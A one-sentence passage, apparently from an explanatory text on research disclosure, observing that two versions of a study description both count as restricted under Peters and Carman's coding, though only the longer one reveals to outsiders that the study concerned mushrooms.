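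Either version would count as restricted under Peters and Carman's coding, but a doctor or a bank would learn that the study was about mushrooms only from the longer one.
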